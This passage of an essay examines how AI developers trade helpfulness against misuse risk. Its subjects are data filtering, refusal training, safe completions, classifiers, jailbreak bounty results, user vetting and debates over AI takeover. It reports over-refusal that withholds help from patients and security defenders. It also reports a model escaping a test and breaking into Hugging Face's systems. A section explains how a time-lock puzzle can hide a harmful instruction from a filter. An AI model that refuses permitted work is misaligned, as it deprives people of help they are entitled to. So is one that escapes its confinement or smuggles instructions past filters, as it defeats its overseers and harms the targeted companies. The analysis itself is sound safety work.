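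When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, the modules did much better than filtering. With a subject's module off, an 800-million-parameter model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. However, a model that has had 60% of the usual training still has some knowledge of virology.

These experiments also measured how well models predicted text, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model could still do any particular task. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will, according to its article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to unwanted behavior instead of knowledge, in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

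### What an ignorant model gets wrong

Suppose a developer removes everything about poisonous gases from the home assistant's training text. The woman tells it that bleach hasn't removed the stains in her bath and that she is going to add a cleaner containing ammonia. An assistant trained on text about household accidents would tell her to stop and open a window. The filtered assistant might suggest a brush without mentioning the danger. The filtering also prevents almost no harm, because anyone who wanted to misuse the information could find it in the warning on the bottle.

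A model that knows nothing about a subject doesn't automatically say so. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions and had another model judge the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. They included one that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and a claim that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. Removing medical knowledge would therefore not have protected someone who wanted to stop taking an epilepsy drug, because the model might still have written a plan, and the plan would have been worse.

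Further training can fix part of this. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models that had never seen medical tokens declined about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained on data with whole documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

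So a model can recognise and avoid a subject without understanding it, but its recognition is crude. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A home assistant with the same weakness might decline every question about household chemicals because it couldn't tell a dangerous mixture from a harmless one.

A better remedy is to give the model the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An assistant that can read the label on the bleach could therefore still give the warning, and a laboratory could supply a filtered model with the papers it needs. Supplying documents makes up for some of the missing knowledge, but it also weakens the protection, because the model will use a dangerous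 document as readily as a safety leaflet. Filtering therefore protects most when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find.

Vaccine research is a harder case because the helpful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Roland and colleagues note that making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. Their virology module holds whatever the model learned from virology papers, whether about preventing disease or causing it, so switching it off removes both kinds of knowledge. A narrower module might hold only the most dangerous material, but someone would have to decide, paper by paper, what belongs in it. If Aristotle was right that medicine is a two-way power, many papers will be useful for both preventing and causing disease.

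### When harmless text adds up

Even a perfect filter removes only documents that are dangerous on their own, and a model might still infer something dangerous from the rest. Language models are surprisingly good at combining scattered information. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various other places. The model inferred that the city was Paris and could answer questions about it, although no single training example was enough to identify the city.

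Researchers do not yet know whether dangerous skills could arise in this way from text that has passed a realistic filter, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the questions that need research. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) provides some evidence that they could. It reports that withholding the training data for a capability delays the capability by a predictable amount, and that progress on the rest of the text makes up for the missing data. As models improve, they also need less of the withheld data to acquire the capability once that data is available again.

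This is consistent with the finding that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind, but they still got better at medicine. If a certain level of knowledge is enough to help an attacker, the risk depends on when a model reaches that level, not on how far it trails an unfiltered model. A filter might then delay the danger by several years, which would be valuable, but a developer couldn't assume that the next model would be as safe as the last.

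### Why some bad examples help

Removing bad material works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. Models trained on some 4chan text were more toxic at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to steer them away from it. After steering, they were less toxic than models trained only on clean text.

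*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is mainly about low-quality text, mentions this argument and reaches a related conclusion, that it can be best not to filter a language model's training data at all.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for their biology questions because a fact about a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that hasn't read them doesn't know it. They think filtering failed for toxicity because being abusive requires no special information. A model can insult someone using words from any novel, and if it has rarely seen abuse, it is harder to train later to avoid it. Rathi and Radford offer a similar explanation for their success with refusals. Their models only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they had not, which is much easier than distinguishing a cruel sentence from a kind one.

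This is still a hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. But it fits the distinction between capacity and disposition. Filtering training data can remove a capacity that depends on particular facts, whereas a good disposition seems to require some exposure to the behavior it rules out. A developer who wanted an assistant to be ignorant of nerve agents but reliably kind might therefore filter out the relevant chemistry papers and keep some insulting text.

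The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as an effective way to limit some unwanted capabilities, though it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Removing a broad area also takes away more of the knowledge people need. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, likewise finds that unlearning sacrifices some positive uses.

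### Biology and software security

Removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less helpful, but how much depends heavily on the subject. Very few people need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, and most of those who do work in laboratories, where they can consult colleagues and libraries. A general-purpose chatbot that can't discuss this can still answer a nurse's questions about flu jabs. An attacker without training might lose a good deal of help, because the remaining sources are hard to find and understand. Extending the filter to virology in general, and then to biology, removes more and more useful knowledge, so the best target is the narrowest set of facts that an attack depends on.

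Software security has no such narrow target. Suppose a program reserves memory for 64 characters in a login form but copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. A longer entry will spill into the neighbouring memory. Someone who notices this flaw can add a check or start planning a break-in. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw first, and finding it is often the hardest part.

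The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which the programmer doesn't need to do to repair it. A developer could try to remove only the model's skill at building attacks. But security staff often build a harmless version of an attack to prove that a flaw is real and check that the repair works, so they would lose the model's help with this. They also use descriptions of old attacks to learn which mistakes to look for.

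Removing the texts about security may not remove the skill. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the main network. A large model that understood the code well could probably see that nothing checks the length of the entry, even without having read a paper about such mistakes. To prevent that, a developer would have to make the model worse at understanding programs, and writing and correcting programs is one of these models' main uses. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Software security is probably the clearest example, and there the developer has to leave the skill in the model and control who can use it and for what.

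## Refusing harmful requests and vetting users

A developer who leaves a dangerous skill in a model has to sort the requests that use it. Suppose someone asks the home assistant how many of the woman's sleeping tablets would be dangerous. The person asking may be the woman herself, whose grandson has just come out of her bathroom holding the bottle, or the relative with bad motives. The question and the true answer are the same in both cases. The assistant can refuse, answer in full, answer in part, or try to find out who is asking.

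### Learning when to refuse

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still answer one because the wording is unfamiliar. It may also decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, a mistake researchers call over-refusal.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test of 450 prompts that checks for both mistakes, refusing safe requests and answering unsafe ones. It pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, with similar prompts that are unsafe. The lab now marks the test as saturated, which usually means current models do too well on it for the scores to distinguish them.

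Judging what a user intends is harder than recognising a harmless use of the word "kill". In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Someone with bad intentions could therefore have got the details by using technical language, and an honest stage technician who wrote casually would have been refused.

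### Giving the safe part of an answer

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose judging the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. Their method, safe completions, trains a model to choose between answering in full, giving general information without the dangerous details, and refusing with an explanation and a better alternative. During training, each answer earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

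Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that severely breaches OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward, however helpful it is. The scores in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
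| The same, with one slightly risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The rule makes a bare refusal a poor choice whenever the model can offer something better. But the last row shows a weakness: a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh the penalty for a mild breach.

The question about sleeping tablets suits this method well. The assistant can tell the woman to ring a poisons line at once, which signs to watch for and what to tell the doctor, without saying what dose is fatal. That answer gives her almost everything she needs while giving the relative very little. The method works less well for the flaw in the login form, because the attacker and the programmer who repairs it both need to know where it is.

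OpenAI tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them innocent. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence against the trade-off claim, since helpfulness rose without any loss of safety.

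A larger test used about 9,000 prompts and had a model grade the answers. The safe-completion model's answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain came from better refusals, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a refusal that adds safety advice. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild.

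GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, improved on o3 by more. Its safety score was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so its training method can't account for all of the improvement.

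Some later work keeps the refusal but tries to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model to explain why it is refusing and suggest a constructive alternative.

### When harm is rare

A filter for harmful requests has the same problem as the crisis detector. When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a small error rate blocks many more honest people than attackers. If 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The second column of figures shows the results if the same filter wrongly blocked only a tenth as many harmless requests.

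| | 0.5% wrongly blocked | 0.05% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 16% |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | 53 | 5 |

With the lower error rate, the system wrongly blocks about 4,500 fewer honest requests and lets no extra harmful ones through. Cutting the number of missed harmful requests to a tenth would stop only four or five more of them. Which improvement is better depends on what the requests are for. Blocking 53 students' chemistry questions would clearly be justified if it stopped a nerve-agent attack, but blocking 53 honest requests to stop one rude poem clearly would not.

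An average rate of wrongful blocks also doesn't show which users are blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from biologists, and all 5,000 wrongful blocks are among them. The filter would then wrongly refuse half of the biologists' requests, while most other users would never notice it.

The 95% figure can also mislead, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can suspend an account after repeated warnings, but persistence seems to help. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, tests by the safety company Gray Swan found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

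### Separate programs that check requests and answers

A developer can also have a separate program, called a classifier, check the conversation and block it if necessary. The check then depends less on the model's disposition, which a clever prompt might change.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents Anthropic's version. The company writes a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses it to generate many artificial examples to train the classifiers. If the rules change, it can generate new examples. In the first system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic also trained them on large collections of harmless text to reduce mistaken refusals.

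Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that this first system refused 0.38% of real requests and increased computation by 23%. They then built three replacements. They first had one classifier read the request and the answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This worked better but needed more computation. They then added a first stage that needs less computation, checks every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones.

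In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of what is needed. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The testers tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a weakness is serious if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

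| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing, but the size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, or from 3,800 to 500 per million. But their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

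The evidence that the newer system stops more harm is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts, but at the older system's rate they would have found only about four, so the difference could easily be luck. No tester found a method that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. However, experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

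In another test, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe on its own let about 1.4% succeed when Anthropic set it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. An attacker who could adapt to the probe would probably succeed more often. Still, these results show that a classifier can make harmful answers much harder to get while interrupting very few ordinary users, at least for a narrow subject that few people need to ask about.

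### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

Tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether any filter could guarantee protection against attacks, and prove that for some models, every filter of a certain kind fails.

Their main theorem is about a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. The filter must run much faster than the model, because otherwise it would take as much computation as the model and might need safeguards of its own. It has access to the model's answers during training but not to the model's internals. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long series of steps.

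In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can take a shortcut. She calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and works out 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a huge number of squarings, the shortcut stays quick, but as far as anyone knows, the repeated squaring can't be sped up, even with many computers.

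Ball and colleagues use a puzzle like this to turn a harmful instruction into digits that look random. Writing a prompt involves many choices between equally natural words, and they use the digits to make those choices, so the result reads like an innocent prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits, take the time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A faster filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

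They also prove that a filter that reads answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, because the harm in the answer is itself locked in a puzzle. This represents cases in which nobody can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients.

The theorems prove that such models exist but don't show that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when a thief stole over $60 million in the Ethereum cryptocurrency in 2016 through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. That is a good reason not to rely on an outside filter that uses little computation to contain a model that may be hiding something. But we can infer little from it about how often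 a filter will stop an ordinary user from getting a dangerous recipe out of an ordinary model.

The paper's title also overstates its results. A filter with no guarantee may still block nearly all the harmful requests it receives, which is separation in the sense used here. The theorems don't cover filters with access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe, though they don't show that such access would be enough.

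### Scoring refusals and answers together

A model that refused everything would pass any test that counted only harmful answers, so several newer tests also count refusals of harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject, and scores each model separately for risk and over-refusal.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index, a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusals get more weight because the harms are severe. The index draws on five tests, including a version of Fortress.

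The choice of weight matters a great deal. Suppose refusals of harmful requests counted twice as much as answers to harmless ones in a simple average. A model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100. A model that refused every harmful request and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 88% of harmful requests and answered 94% of harmless ones. A hospital might much prefer the last model, but it couldn't identify it from the score alone.

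The average also doesn't reflect how rare harmful requests are. In the example of a million requests, a one-point change in the refusal rate would affect one harmful request, but about 10,000 harmless ones if it applied to all of them. The index's distortion is smaller than those figures suggest, because its harmless prompts concern the same subjects as its harmful ones and most everyday questions are unlike either. But a company choosing a model should look at the two rates separately and apply them to its own users.

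Artificial Analysis started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right response depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also excludes many of the requests for which help and harm are hardest to separate, so a high score wouldn't show how a model handles, for example, someone who suspects her daughter of theft.

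The index compares products as much as models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, where separate classifiers may also be running, and tests models with published weights without them. This reflects an attacker's options, because an attacker can download a model with published weights and run it without classifiers.

Safeguards also vary between commercial products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards on two of four leading models for under $300 each, but did not break those on the other two. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got potentially useful information for planning attacks from all four chatbots it tested. The article also reports that Anthropic questioned whether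 the information was better than an internet search would provide, OpenAI said the GAO's report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own, and Google said the tests used earlier models.

### The harm of saying too little

Refusing can cause harm by omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured what medical AI leaves out. They made 1,000 variants from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Doctors, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

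Following an AI system's medical advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In over 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. Testing only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of these errors.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that the doctor doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was safer than that. If a system had refused every case, the doctor would have faced the same 37% risk unless she got advice elsewhere.

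The study doesn't show that safety training caused the omissions, because the systems may have lacked the missing information. But prompting the general-purpose models to be more complete improved their scores, which suggests that some of them had information they left out.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested more directly for omissions caused by caution. Most of its 60 medical scenarios were designed so that the right answer would conflict with a model's safety training. In one, a patient takes a high daily dose of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Her psychiatrist has retired, her family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and she has ten days of tablets left but a six-week wait for an appointment. She asks how to reduce the dose safely.

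Claude Opus declined to give her a schedule in all five of its graded answers, but it warned her not to stop suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. When Gringras rewrote the case as a question from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule all five times. Across five models, answers to patients were 13 percentage points less likely than answers to doctors to include the important steps that conflicted with safety training. There was no significant difference for other steps.

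The broader result is less certain than this example. Gringras worked alone and chose scenarios in which caution was likely to do harm. The two versions of each case differed in more than who was asking. When Claude Opus scored the answers, omissions were worse in answers to patients than in answers to doctors by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. When a different model scored them, the gap was 0.22 overall and only 0.06 for Claude Opus's own answers. The benefit of the schedule is also doubtful, since ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

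This scenario is nearly the reverse of Bowen Wan's case, in which her parents say that ChatGPT should have refused to write a plan for stopping her epilepsy drug. Wan could have asked her neurologist, whereas the patient in this scenario was going to run out of tablets regardless of the model's response. A rule against writing such schedules protects people like Wan but may fail people like this patient, so the model should at least check whether a doctor is available before it refuses.

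Security staff make a similar complaint. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that refusals slow defenders down in an emergency, while attackers can use models that don't refuse. His main example is the response of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and the switch delayed their response.

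Bianco works for Cisco, which sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in how companies defend themselves. He describes one incident in detail but gives no figures for how often refusals obstruct defenders. He says that freely available models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones. If so, a defender can keep one ready and lose little by using it, but if they are still well behind, refusals by the best models do deny attackers something valuable. His advice to measure refusals and prepare a substitute makes sense either way.

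### Letting some users through

The natural remedy is to give doctors and security staff a less restricted version of the AI system. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the research organisation GovAI, lists access control as one of five kinds of safeguard in current use.

A claim in the prompt isn't enough to vet a user. The models in Gringras's study gave more information to a user who claimed to be a psychiatrist, but they couldn't verify the claim. A model that relies on such claims gives more information to people who lie about their profession than to honest patients. Vetting has to happen outside the conversation, for example through a medical licence check or a contract with a hospital.

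When it works, vetting can recover much of the help that a filter blocks. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests come from people who could pass a check, while only 5 of the 95 harmful requests come from accounts that have passed one. Exempting those accounts restores 80% of the lost help and lets 5 more harmful requests through. But those 5 may matter more than the other 90 if they come from skilled attackers who worked to get approved.

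OpenAI and Anthropic both used arrangements of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the public version of the model refuses advanced requests about breaking into computer systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

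Anthropic offers two models, Claude Fable and the less restricted Claude Mythos. Their *System Card* (2026) warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Bianco complains that Fable combines better security skills with tighter restrictions, so a defender who can get only Fable may mainly notice what it refuses to do.

Vetting most benefits people who are easy to check, such as staff at large companies, government agencies and well-known laboratories. A volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of hospitals use may have no employer to vouch for her. A student, a small clinic or a researcher in a country the AI developer doesn't serve may have the same problem. These people are often the least able to pay for expert help, so they may lose the most when the public version of a model refuses. Attackers will look for flaws in the volunteer's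 software even if nobody with full access to the model is checking it.

A developer could reduce this unfairness by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a record of published repairs or a reference from someone it has already approved. It could also grant access to one function at a time. A volunteer who wants to find flaws in her own program could prove that she controls it and get help with that program only. This would be much safer than a general exemption and would require less of her than a background check.

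Vetting establishes who someone is and what they have done before. It can't detect intentions an applicant has kept secret, or predict that a trusted employee will become angry with their company next year. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets its access. Developers can watch approved accounts for unusual behaviour, but a security tester's normal work looks a lot like an attack. Close monitoring may also expose patients' records or a company's unfixed security flaws to the developer.

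Vetting users also doesn't protect anyone from what a model does on its own. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed its model's guardrails. OpenAI knew who was running the test, and nobody had asked the model to break into another company.

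## Limiting what an AI agent can change

To guard against harm that an AI agent causes on its own initiative, a developer can limit what the agent can change. The pharmacy's computer, for example, limits the home assistant's orders whatever the assistant intends. Some AI researchers argue that such limits will fail for the systems that could help most, because an AI able to solve the world's largest problems would also be able to escape from its operators or overpower them.

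### The argument from powerful AI

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of things people do with their minds. His list of reasons to expect disaster contains an argument that runs:

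1. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't remove the danger, because other developers will later build stronger ones.
2. Somebody therefore has to use an AI for a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills us.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to perform a pivotal act.
4. An AI strong enough to perform one has general skills, which also work on problems its makers would rather it didn't solve.
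5. Given such skills and some channel to the outside world, such as email, an AI could acquire the means to overpower humanity.
6. So any AI that can help in this way can also kill everyone, and we survive only if something in its design keeps it from doing so.

Yudkowsky supports premise 4 with a comparison. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the same method works for both.

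According to this claim, an AI system would use the same capacities to help and to harm. Yudkowsky still thinks a safe disposition is possible. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But nobody has that textbook, and he worries that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave no one to try again.

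Yudkowsky's argument also concerns only help that would stop another company from building something dangerous. He accepts that weak systems can be safe, and gives a sponge as an example, so a home assistant that safely reorders tablets doesn't refute him.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, discusses two proposals for getting an AI's help without the danger. Senior figures in AI had suggested the first, an AI that would only talk. It would need no robot or laboratory to persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. The supplement argues that if good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can present them now. If they aren't, the AI would have to predict people's reactions in detail and steer them to a conclusion they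 would otherwise resist, which takes general and very dangerous skills.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which politicians are open to argument but short of time. An AI could answer all their questions accurately at any hour. In the persuasion experiments, the AI beat elite debaters largely by writing more and faster, which needn't involve manipulation. But its persuasive effects were modest and mostly faded within months. An AI no more persuasive than that would be unlikely to get reluctant governments to ban an industry.

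The second attempt is an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a simple, trusted program checks. This seems much safer, but the supplement's objection is that it is unclear which proof would prevent someone else's AI from ruining the future. "I am safe to use" is an English sentence, not a mathematical statement. If governments banned every AI except proof-finders, the protection would come entirely from the ban.

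That objection is right about stopping other developers, but it understates how useful the proof-finder would be. A proof can show that a program never copies in more characters than it has room for, which would rule out the flaw in the login form. Such proofs can do little harm, and having them for the world's most important software would bring a large benefit by making it harder for anyone, including an escaped AI, to break in.

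A system with a narrow output can still have broad capabilities, though. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI cited this as an example of why research needs tighter controls than ordinary use.

### Is there a useful AI that is still too weak to win?

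Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the argument. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that people would almost certainly lose control of the future if very powerful AI systems with the wrong aims were already running on a server farm.

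Christiano rejects premises 2 and 3. He argues that AI systems improve gradually, so weaker ones will already be speeding up research, including safety research, before any can overpower humanity. These weaker systems can also demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow. The risk can therefore fall a great deal without any single pivotal act. He adds that an AI company powerful enough to impose a pivotal act on the world could impose anything else too, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat.

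He also expects the first very useful systems to learn small tasks, with quick feedback, and then combine them in large projects alongside people. If so, no AI has to leap suddenly from safe exercises to redesigning the world. People could also check what the systems propose, because in nearly every field verifying a solution is much easier than coming up with one.

The main question in the dispute seems to me to be whether people can check an AI's work, and the answer varies by subject. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a chemist can test whether a new battery holds its charge. But the supplement points out that people might not be able to tell whether an AI's blueprint for a radically new technology is safe to build, and a plan for making AI safe may be similarly hard to check.

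Events have supported Christiano's claim that AI would become useful in research before it could overpower anyone, but they haven't shown that the useful period will be long enough. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures that Christiano gave in November 2026, while he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaking for himself. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks an attempt to overthrow a government could succeed as early as 2027, and that none of the available remedies for cheating and deception by AI models is yet reliable. His disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore offers little reassurance to developers who rush. It implies that developers can get a lot of help from AI before it becomes dangerous,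 provided they can tell when that will happen and stop before then.

### Four ways to ask for less

Other replies to Yudkowsky change the kind of AI that people build. Each gives up some help.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes many bounded services instead of one all-purpose agent. One service might read the woman's prescription, another compare prices and a third place the order, each with a fixed task, budget and stopping point. Services would also develop new services, so Drexler thinks civilisation could get the benefits of superintelligence without a single system that has long-term goals of its own. The woman would lose an assistant that could connect separate facts, for example that she began skipping tablets in the week her daughter stopped visiting. Someone would also have to restrict communication between the services, because bounded services that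 freely exchange messages may behave like one unbounded agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would produce theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities instead of confident guesses. The drawback is that it would not do work for people. It could tell the woman that she will probably run out of tablets on Thursday, but somebody else would have to order them.

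Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. This restores some of the lost help, but safety then depends on the estimates and on where the developer sets the threshold. A user could also undo the restriction by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what to do next and feeding each answer to a program that carries it out. The paper is a research plan, so it doesn't measure how much help such a system would keep.

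Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should avoid systems with all three. His proposal would allow a highly intelligent program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a self-driving car, which acts on its own but can't write a computer virus. This would keep most of the help people get from AI in medicine and science, but give up agents that can take over any long, open-ended job, which many AI companies most want to sell. The limit is also hard to enforce, because a few lines of code can turn a chatbot into an agent by running it in a loop.

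InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly well-intentioned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. In saying this, they concede much of Yudkowsky's argument. Their proposal would also give up the largest benefits of AI for as long as the limits stay low.

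The proposal leaves open who would enforce the cap. OpenAI suggests basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its score changing.

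### Why more options help with most goals

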